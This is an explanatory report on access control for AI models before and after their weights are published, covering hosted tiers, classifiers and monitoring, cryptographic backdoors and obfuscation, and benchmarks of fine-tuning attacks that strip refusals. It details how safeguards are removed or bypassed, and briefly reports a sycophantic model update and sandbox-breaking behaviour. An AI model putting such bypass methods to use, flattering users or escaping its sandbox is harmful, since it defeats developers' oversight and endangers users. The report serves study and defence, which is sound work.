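# Open-weight release and access control after a model's parameters are published

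## What a developer controls on its own servers and gives up with the weights

Open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, so that anyone can download them and run the model. The other common way to offer a model is hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company and users send requests over the internet. A developer that hosts its model can sort users into access tiers with different permitted capabilities, so that a vetted security firm gets help with attack code that an anonymous subscriber does not. Once the weights are published, the model can run on machines the developer does not control. Access controls that depend on the developer's servers don't work on those machines, and the only ones that can remain are those that rest on something else the developer has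 kept, such as a missing part of the model, a secret key, a sealed processor or a legal right.

### Weights, running a model, and changing it

A language model takes in text as a list of numbers and applies a long series of multiplications and additions to them. The weights, or parameters, are the constants in that arithmetic. Training adjusts billions of them in small steps until the model predicts text well, and running the model doesn't change them. Each pass produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, appends it and repeats the pass. This software is fairly generic, and the differences that make one model better than another at chemistry or finding bugs are almost entirely in the weights. A holder, meaning anyone with a usable copy of the weights, therefore has the model.

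Anyone who holds the weights also needs hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta published. The model fills 405 gigabytes of processor memory at one byte per weight and 810 at two. The one-byte version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, so the processors alone cost about $200,000. Holders can rent the machines instead, and some models with 8 billion weights run on a personal computer. Cost does exclude people who can't afford the hardware, but the developer cannot adjust it for individual users.

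Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It takes far less data and computing than the original training, but the largest models still need a lot of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the requirement for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes. Developers can avoid much of this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method, trains two thin matrices B and A and adds their product to a fixed matrix of weights W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 16,384 rows and as many columns, it holds about 268 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 524,000, or 0.2% as many.

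Developers themselves use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are a safeguard (any measure meant to stop harmful use) built into the weights, so every copy includes them. But anyone who has a copy can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defense can at best make removing them laborious. The paper counts fine-tuning as one form of tampering, along with other changes to a model's weights or internal computation, such as deleting selected weights or merging two models.

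### Hosted tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, are an unusually clear example of access tiers because they are two configurations "sharing identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is for individuals and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

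While Fable 5.1 handles a request, a probe (a small detector) monitors the model's activations and flags anything that looks like cybersecurity work. A classifier, which is a separate language model trained on examples of harmful exchanges, then checks the flagged traffic. The system combines the two results to block the conversation or let it continue. On most interfaces, a blocked user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

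A subscriber and a vetted security team use the same weights, but the software around those weights gives them very different capabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off turned known crashes in Firefox 147 into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers triggered consistently during the tests and Opus 4.8 answered instead. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and it calls breaking through the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

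A developer can offer more than two tiers of access to one set of weights. When Anthropic launched the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it planned a program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. Any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws, without getting direct access to the model.

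Vetted access began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that secure critical software. The program started with roughly 50 partners and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet security requirements before joining. Access widened in October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers that security teams can apply for, all including Mythos 5.1. According to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the program had previously offered a single level of access to the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

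The arrangement has not changed with the newer models. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) still listed Glasswing that month as a way to reach Mythos. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work.

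OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses some cyber requests. OpenAI offers fuller capabilities through Daybreak, a program for security professionals that it split into two tiers in August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorized vulnerability research and initially available to select customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's claim that the new model beats Astra on most cyber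 tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

Further training changes a model's weights, so publishing the original model does not release the further-trained version. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.1, it would also be publishing Mythos 5.1, because the two share the same weights. If OpenAI published Astra but kept GPT-6 Cyber back, the weights produced by the extra cyber training would stay on its servers, although Astra's own abilities would be out and anyone with its weights could attempt similar training. Two developers can therefore offer customers similar tiers but be in quite different positions after publishing a model's weights.

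### Which machine each control needs

Enforcing an access tier can mean preventing a use, detecting it so that someone able to act learns of it, or undoing it. Undoing is limited to taking a capability away from people who already had it or repairing a faulty model for everyone who uses it, and it does not reverse earlier harm. Hosted controls include all three kinds of enforcement, and the weaknesses of one are tolerable partly because the others can compensate.

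Identity checks come before any use and run on the account system of the developer or its cloud partner, sometimes with outside help. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that Anthropic would use a verification company called Persona to ask for a government ID and a live selfie for certain features. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks. These checks work only because users can't reach the model without passing them.

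Input and output filters have to sit on the path between the user and the model. A classifier that reads text can run on any machine along that path, but Anthropic's probe reads activations, which exist only on the machine running the model. That machine can belong to another company, as GovCloud belongs to Amazon, but the user must not control it. Casper and colleagues think it is worth shipping filters with published weights, but they say anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable them.

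Rate limits cap how much one account can request in a given time, and are enforced by the servers that accept the requests. They mainly limit the scale of misuse, which matters a great deal in automated hacking, but a user can still get a single harmful answer.

Monitoring requires a record of requests, which accumulates on the servers that receive them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to catch attacks that can't be detected from a single request. Quick Online Tips describes this retention as the default in November, with additional safeguards that let enterprises avoid it. An earlier Anthropic help page made retention a condition of verified cyber access, which gave customers fewer blocks. OpenAI similarly subjects GPT-6 Cyber to cyber-specific monitoring and to checks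 on whether the model's behavior matches what the user has authority to do.

Account bans use the same account system as identity checks. Solaiman and colleagues note that a developer can authenticate the users of a hosted model and block any of them at any time. People still misuse hosted accounts, and a banned user can try to return under another name.

A developer can patch a model, or the software around it, on its own servers, and every user then gets the changed version. Patches can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it claims no loss of robustness. A developer can also withdraw a model entirely. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, Anthropic suspended both models on June 12, 2026, after a US government export-control directive. Anthropic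 later announced in a notice on the models' launch page that both were available again.

| Control | What it enforces | Where it has to run | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Prevention | Account system of the developer or host | Decide who reaches which tier | At most a form at the first download; copies pass on without it |
| Input and output filters | Prevention | Between user and model; probes on the machine running the model | Apply to every request | The holder can leave them out |
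| Rate limits | Prevention, of large-scale use | Servers that accept requests | The developer sets the cap | The holder's hardware sets the cap |
| Usage monitoring | Detection | Servers that accept requests | Patterns show up across requests and accounts | No central record exists |
| Account bans | Undoing | Account system | Cut off one user | There is no account to close |
| Patches | Undoing | Servers holding the model and its filters | Reach every user at once | Reach only holders who install them |
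| Withdrawal | Undoing | Same servers | Ends use of the model | Ends downloads from the developer; existing copies still work |
| Trained refusals | Prevention | In the weights, so on any machine | Work alongside the other controls | Travel with the copy until a holder trains them away |

The table makes hosted access look slightly better than it is, because it shows what each control can do when it works. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the filters on any topic, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one within a brief testing window. Anthropic says that stopping every such technique is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.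 This argument is sound for a hosted model, but it depends entirely on detection and undoing. It does not apply to published weights, because the holder sends no requests for the developer to watch.

Even without the weights, a customer can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's classifiers also screen for this, and the company is concerned that distillation would produce a model with near-frontier abilities but without Anthropic's safeguards.

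### What publication changes besides the controls

Casper and colleagues describe difficulties beyond the loss of filters and logs. Many people modify a published model, combine it with other models and redistribute it, often across borders. Any of them can introduce harmful behavior that a later user mistakenly attributes to the original developer, which makes responsibility hard to assign. It is also hard to find out how many people use a model and for what, so even a conscientious developer has trouble learning whether its release did harm.

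Casper and colleagues illustrate irreversibility with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluation after the release found that the new version flattered and agreed with users far too readily and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, though this did not help anyone the flawed one had already misled. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. OpenAI could not have recalled that model. Deleting the files from its own page would have made the model somewhat harder to find, but existing copies would have kept working and circulating. The comparison does not imply that gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault.

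Users can reasonably see a developer's power to recall a model as a risk. Fable 5's customers lost access to their model for a time because of a government directive that most of them had no part in. Someone running published weights on their own hardware does not face this risk, and Solaiman and colleagues count stable access to a fixed version, along with privacy for sensitive data, among the main benefits of local hosting. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model with published weights, with making independent safety research on near-frontier systems possible. No technical arrangement lets a developer recall a model from people who misuse it without also being able to take it from people who use it well.

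The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's hosted tier for defenders, handicap them against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The size of the handicap depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the lag at 6 to 12 months.

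### Published and distributed weights

A developer can deliver weights to chosen recipients, such as a government department or a hospital, without making them public. These are called distributed weights, and they may be encrypted or incomplete. Distribution is a broader notion than publication, and enforcement differs because two things can remain in place after delivery.

A developer that shares its weights privately instead of publishing them knows who has a copy. It can check identities before handing anything over, write conditions into a contract, and sue a recipient that breaks them. If the copy is complete and readable, the developer keeps no other control. The recipient can switch off filters and fine-tune the model exactly as someone with a published copy can, and the developer learns of it only if the recipient reports it or someone inspects.

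A developer can also use technical means to keep some control over the copy itself. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server, locking the model to particular secure hardware, and encrypting it in a way that lets users run it without decrypting it. They do not count any of these as open-weight release in the traditional sense, because the user cannot run the full model independently. The encryption method is also far from practical for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, because existing frameworks handle models with tens of millions.

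Neither form of control survives a leak. If one recipient posts a complete, readable copy on a public site, the weights are effectively published. The developer's contract binds that recipient but not anyone who downloads the file later.

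## What follows in theory from holding all the parameters

Most access controls fail once someone holds a complete, readable copy of the weights. This follows from how a model runs and doesn't depend on any experiment.

1. Three things determine a model's output: its weights, the input, and the software that does the arithmetic and picks each fragment of text.
2. On their own machine, a holder controls all three. They can enter any input, change any weight, and skip any program that the developer shipped alongside the weights.
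3. A rule about who may use a capability has to act through at least one of these. The holder can leave out a rule in the software, retrain or edit a rule in the weights, and try any password the model might be waiting for.
4. A rule can therefore bind the holder only if it depends on something they lack, such as a part of the model, a secret, or a way into a sealed processor.

Law works differently, because it leaves the holder able to run the computation and attaches a penalty to doing so.

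Step 3 means only that nothing prevents the holder from trying. Someone who can alter any of 405 billion numbers may not know which ones to alter, just as someone who can type any password may never find the right one. So the argument shows where a lock could still exist, but not how hard it would be to break.

Controls on hosted models aren't proven to work either. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are large computational barriers to filtering both prompts and answers. But a host can at least watch for failures and respond to them.

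### Four ways around a restriction

A holder who wants a restricted capability can alter the model until the capability comes out, or teach the model the capability from other data. They can also obtain the missing secret, whether a key or a withheld part of the model, from someone who has it. Or they can use a different model. They will usually take the cheapest route, so the restriction is worth

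min(cost of altering, cost of learning, cost of the secret, cost of another model).

Cost here covers money, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. Altering and learning can both involve fine-tuning, but altering brings out something the weights already contain, while learning adds something they don't. The formula slightly overstates the protection, because a holder can combine routes, for instance by stealing part of a withheld module and training a replacement for the rest.

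Suppose a developer publishes a model with a locked chemistry capability. Recovering it by altering the weights would cost $1 million, relearning it from published papers would cost $50,000, and buying the key from a careless customer would cost $5,000. An attacker then needs to spend only $5,000, and making the weights ten times harder to alter would not raise that figure. If another published model already answers the same questions, the attacker needs to spend only about the price of a download. An experiment that measures the cost of only one route therefore gives an upper limit on the lock's protection, because another route may be cheaper.

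The holder who matters most is the most skilled one who is willing to share. Once that person restores a restricted capability and posts the modified weights, everyone else can get it with little effort or money. Even if nobody removes the restriction, the capability becomes easier to get as newer models are published. If published models trail hosted ones by 6 to 12 months, as in the estimates that Casper and colleagues cite, a holder who is willing to wait can get a restricted frontier capability after roughly that long, unless later developers restrict it too.

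Developers can try to make retraining take more computation. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes methods that do this by slowing training down. The paper's own method, SpecDef, uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, multiplying by 1 can be replaced with multiplying by 1,000 and then by 1/1,000. The output stays the same, but a small change to the second factor now has a thousand times the effect, so training has to proceed in far smaller steps. SpecDef does something similar to whole weight matrices. The paper proves that this slows ordinary training, but also that an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed with a linear increase in the model's size. This limit applies to a broad class of methods that slow training, and the paper finds no existing training-resistance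 method with a theoretical guarantee.

### Absent, suppressed and scrambled capabilities

Which of the four costs matters most depends on what the published weights contain.

A capability is suppressed if the weights contain it but further training keeps it from showing, as with refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, so more fine-tuning can revive them with little effort. Many "unlearning" methods, meant to delete knowledge, seem to suppress it instead. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art unlearning methods. Those examples can't have taught the model the missing subject, so the knowledge must have been there already. Whether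 someone can recover a suppressed capability usually depends on the resources needed to alter the weights.

A model lacks a capability if filtering the training data kept the weights from acquiring it, or if the developer left out the module that contains it. Altering the rest of the model can't bring it out, so the holder has to teach the model the capability with other data, get the missing module, or use another model. Teaching it can take little effort. According to the same framework, models that learn well from their prompts can use knowledge that the holder pastes in.

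In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for caution about treating missing information as evidence of tamper resistance. They consider a model that computes detailed features of its input and then combines them in a last layer. If the developer sets that layer to give the same constant for every input, the output contains no information about the right answer. But the model still computes the features, and in a special case one training step restores the capability. They use this kind of argument to dispute O'Brien and colleagues' claim that data filtering makes a model resistant to tampering.

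The opposite mistake is also possible, because a capability that looks absent in a test may only be suppressed. In another of the paper's examples, a model consists of a single number that starts at zero. It trains once on a harmful label, either +1 or −1, and then on many harmless examples labeled zero. Each harmless example shrinks the number by the same fraction until the output looks like zero, but the number's sign still shows whether the harmful label was +1 or −1.

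A scrambled capability is in the weights but works only after a secret has rearranged them, as in the tiered language models of *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026). Someone who holds the weights can look for the secret, buy it from an authorized user, or try to recover the capability by fine-tuning without it. Scrambling could in principle be as strong as encryption or as weak as a refusal, and calling the secret a "key" doesn't establish which. *SpanKey* (2026), another keyed scheme, expressly disclaims cryptographic guarantees. Its threat model includes an attacker who has the weights but not the secret matrix. It assumes that rate limits and account checks restrict this attacker's queries, since unlimited queries could help to estimate the secret, but neither restricts someone who runs published weights on their own computer.

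### Revocation and patches

Revoking a published model would mean changing or disabling every copy. The developer has no list of copies, and running a copy requires no outside connection because it is only arithmetic on local hardware. Building an expiry date into the model doesn't help, because the model can get the current date only from its input or from the software around it, and whoever holds the copy controls both.

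A patch for a published model changes only the copies whose holders install it. People who downloaded the model to misuse it have no reason to install a patch that makes misuse harder, so the people who install it are mainly those who weren't misusing the model. Patches work better against flaws that hurt the holder, such as a weakness that lets outsiders hijack a company's assistant, because the holder also wants those flaws fixed.

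A developer that has kept something back has more control over later use. If every use needs a module on the developer's server, the developer can refuse the next request. But if a customer only has to apply a key once to local weights, the developer can't take back the unlocked model afterward, just as it can't take back the original weights.

### Obfuscation

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that holding a model's parameters gives someone access to everything in the model, because a person can have a program without understanding it. Ordinary encryption can protect a separate module from people without the key, but anyone with the key has to decrypt the module before running it, and then has a readable copy to pass on. Stronger protection would require weights that anyone can run but nobody can reverse-engineer.

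A program obfuscator takes a program P and produces another program, O(P), that computes the same function but is unintelligible. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first appeared in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues formalized the ideal version as a "virtual black box": anything someone can efficiently work out from O(P), they could also work out by querying P and reading the answers. In one of the paper's motivating examples, which resembles an access tier, a seller with a fast factoring algorithm wants to sell a program that uses it for weaker tasks without handing over the algorithm. With a virtual black box, a developer could publish a model containing a password check, and having the code wouldn't help anyone get past it.

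Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that having its code reveals no more than querying it. Let α and β be random strings of k bits. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only query C and D would have to guess α, and each guess succeeds with probability 2^−k, so to them C looks like a program that always outputs zeros. Someone who has both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get a 1. With some extra work, the proof extends to a single program that combines C and D.

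For programs written as circuits, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Efficient obfuscators could be used to build such functions, so the proof that efficient obfuscators are impossible doesn't need this assumption. The paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a language model doesn't look much like the programs C and D used in it. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular useful program. Even an ideal obfuscator wouldn't prevent copying, because anyone who has the obfuscated program O(P) can copy it.

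The paper also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs have the same size and compute exactly the same function, no efficient test can tell their iO-obfuscated versions apart. This definition does not directly cover a password lock, because a model with a hidden branch and a model without one give different outputs when someone enters the password. But Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient iO scheme hides essentially as much as any other obfuscator would, once the program is padded to the right size, so if some method can hide the lock, iO can too. They also defined, but did not construct, differing-inputs obfuscation, which would fit a password lock almost exactly because it would cover two programs whenever nobody can find an input on which they differ.

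In 2020 cryptographers finally showed how to build iO from assumptions they found reasonable. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), a blog post about the result, called it "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised June 2026) still starts from the premise that iO "remains far from practical". Its scheme speeds up one step of the process by an estimated factor of at least 2^118, which gives some idea of how slow that step was before. Another step still dominates the running time, and the security rests partly on a new assumption about lattices that the paper introduces. *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of PSE, a research group associated with the Ethereum Foundation, set a goal for the third quarter of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input, the length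 of eight letters of plain text. By comparison, a model with 405 billion weights does hundreds of billions of multiplications for every fragment of text it produces.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a model that someone with a secret can trigger. Researchers mostly study backdoors as attacks, but a developer setting up access tiers might want a very similar mechanism, with approved customers holding the secret.

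*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began the formal study of backdoors with cryptographic guarantees. Its general construction works on any classifier and assumes only one-way functions. It adds a digital-signature check alongside the original network. The check treats part of the input as a message and part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the network's output. Anyone can verify a signature, but producing one requires the secret signing key, so even someone with the complete weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

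That guarantee covers only the choice of inputs, and someone who holds the parameters can also read and edit the network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the backdoor undetectable only to someone limited to queries, and they do not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the network. A holder who finds the check can remove it and connect the hidden branch directly. This hardly matters in the paper's setting, where the hidden branch just changes a classifier's answer, but in an access tier the hidden branch is the valuable part. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, build a user-authentication protocol from such backdoors and again prove it robust only against an adversary limited to queries.

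For some networks with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems are hard to solve or, for another type of network, that a planted cluster in a random graph is hard to find. The first-layer weights are supposed to be random, but the trainer draws them from a rigged distribution that looks random. Adding a secret vector to any input then triggers the backdoor. The vector would make a poor access key, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find it by subtraction.

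The same paper describes a limited defense against fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with identical outputs, that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training) cannot change. The conversion builds a kind of error correction into the weights. But the theorem covers only gradient descent, and a holder could remove the error correction by hand before fine-tuning.

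*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist, a trainer can plant backdoors that someone with the full weights can't detect and that observers can't learn to activate from examples. The models must be obfuscated first, so the method is as impractical as iO.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to plant backdoors in deep networks without obfuscation. Under their conditions, even someone with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling from the weights that a backdoor exists. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be bounded whole numbers. The backdoor's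 secret lets the trainer find different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. This could help prove who trained a model, a use close to watermarking, but it doesn't restrict access to a skill such as writing exploits. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out this weakness to them.

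These constructions put the secret into the weights, or into the random numbers used in training, by careful design. Developers more often install a behavior by training on examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if training on labeled examples can install a secret check, someone with the weights and equally many labeled examples can reconstruct the check by rerunning the same training. Training on examples can't install a check that is too hard to learn. In Kaneko's tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a check that depended on one secret position became easier to reconstruct as it became more effective. With a check based on a hard lattice-type problem, both the developer installing it and the person trying to reconstruct it did no better than chance.

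Kaneko's theorem is less damaging to an access key than it first appears, because the holder of the weights also needs labeled examples, including inputs that unlock the model. The weights alone don't supply a representative set, but a few customers who share their prompts might. As Kaneko acknowledges, the theorem also doesn't cover a check written directly into the weights, though a holder might still be able to edit such a check out.

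A proven lock would have to hide both the capability and the input that triggers it from someone who can inspect and change every weight. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls research on mathematically verifiable boundaries promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models. Such a lock would make the model harder to alter, but it would be no harder to learn from other data or use another model, and a customer could still give away the key. The lock would also make the model hard to fine-tune for legitimate purposes, and such fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people want the weights.

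## Experiments on refusals, tamper resistance and filtered training data

Training a model to refuse suppresses a capability without deleting it, so in theory a little more training should bring the capability back, and experiments show that it does. To prevent this, developers have simulated attacks during training, which has helped very little so far, and filtered dangerous subjects out of the training data, which has helped more.

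### Refusals under further training

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it trained a copy of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0% of unsafe prompts, and the copy kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The original model had never refused on the study's cybersecurity tests, so refusals gave no protection there.

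Holders can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, fine-tuned models on ordinary book text that contained no harmful examples, and the models still became more willing to answer harmful requests. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a general-interest text collection quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Circuit breaking is a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful topics. A company that adapts a published model to its own documents may therefore unknowingly pass on a model with weaker safeguards than the one it downloaded.

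### Training against simulated tampering

If a short burst of fine-tuning removes a safeguard, a developer can rehearse that burst while training the model. Tamper-resistant training does this in a loop:

1. Take a copy of the current model and fine-tune it on harmful data for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy now performs the harmful task.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less.
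4. Adjust them again to preserve ordinary abilities, and repeat with a different simulated attack.

Rishub Tamirisa and co-authors published a method of this kind, called TAR, in 2024. A later method, Booster, uses a simpler version that is easy to write down. Let h(θ) be the model's error on harmful examples when its weights are θ, so that a lower value means a more harmful model. One small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size α, changes the weights to θ − α∇h(θ). The attacker's gain from that step is

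h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h(θ)).

Booster multiplies this gain by a constant λ and adds it to the error that safety training already minimizes. Training then favors weights for which one step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. But the formula accounts for only one step, and someone who has the weights can take thousands.

Training a model against simulated attacks can also damage it. According to Hossain and colleagues, Tamirisa and co-authors themselves reported that TAR cut a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it took a lot of computing power and was delicate to run. They cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and harmed unrelated abilities.

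Published claims for such defenses have been hard to trust. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, put the state of the art at several hundred steps when someone other than the inventor runs the attack.

### TamperBench

Part of the problem is that each team picks its own attacks and tests. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same attacks and tests on every model and defense. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary published models. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that defense researchers had hardened and released, including one trained with TAR.

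The nine kinds of tampering include both accidents and deliberate attacks. Two train the model on harmless data and two on harmful data. In each pair, one changes all the weights and the other trains only a low-rank adapter. A fifth uses harmful data translated into French, since damage done in one language can carry over to others. Three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to comply with requests framed in a particular way. The last leaves the weights unchanged and feeds the model optimized numbers alongside the text.

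The benchmark measures both harmfulness and usefulness, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its capabilities is not much use to an attacker. It measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which an automated judge gives each answer between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It measures usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU. The team ran 40 trials for most combinations of model and attack, discarded any that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B reached its highest harmfulness score while the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

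All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning was close behind at 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker does not seem to need a clever method.

Some differences between models that look like tamper resistance mostly have other causes. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, against 0.84 for the largest, but the two refused about equally often, and the smaller model gave worse answers. Safety training before release had no consistent effect. After tampering, Qwen3 models with this training scored slightly lower than their base counterparts, while Llama models with it scored slightly higher, apparently because the training had also made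 them better at following instructions. In preliminary runs on larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful adapter training, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so size alone offers no protection.

To rank the defenses, the team also rebuilt seven of them from their original papers and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Without a defense, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 0.85 under malicious tampering.

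| Defense | What it does in training | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Rehearses attacks and penalizes their success | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two models |
| Booster | Penalizes the gain from one harmful step | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CRL | Pulls the model's internal representations of harmful prompts together | As Booster |
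| RSN-Tune | Adjusts neurons linked to safe behavior | As Booster |
| SDD | Aims to make the model deteriorate under malicious fine-tuning | As Booster |
| CTRL | Rewrites training text into more predictable forms | Still 0.70 or higher on the Llama models, which lose most of their general ability |
| T-Vaccine | Trains the model to withstand disturbances in particular layers | As CTRL |

CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, which is no better than guessing among ten options. CTRL's low scores may be due to the training settings rather than the method, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage.

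TAR comes out ahead, but this would not help a developer much. The released version refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, against 10% for the undefended model. The benefit was larger under a second automated judge, with an average score of 0.41 against 0.76. But the released TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failures to answer in the requested format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%. Few people would choose to run such a model, and an attacker could start from the undefended one instead.

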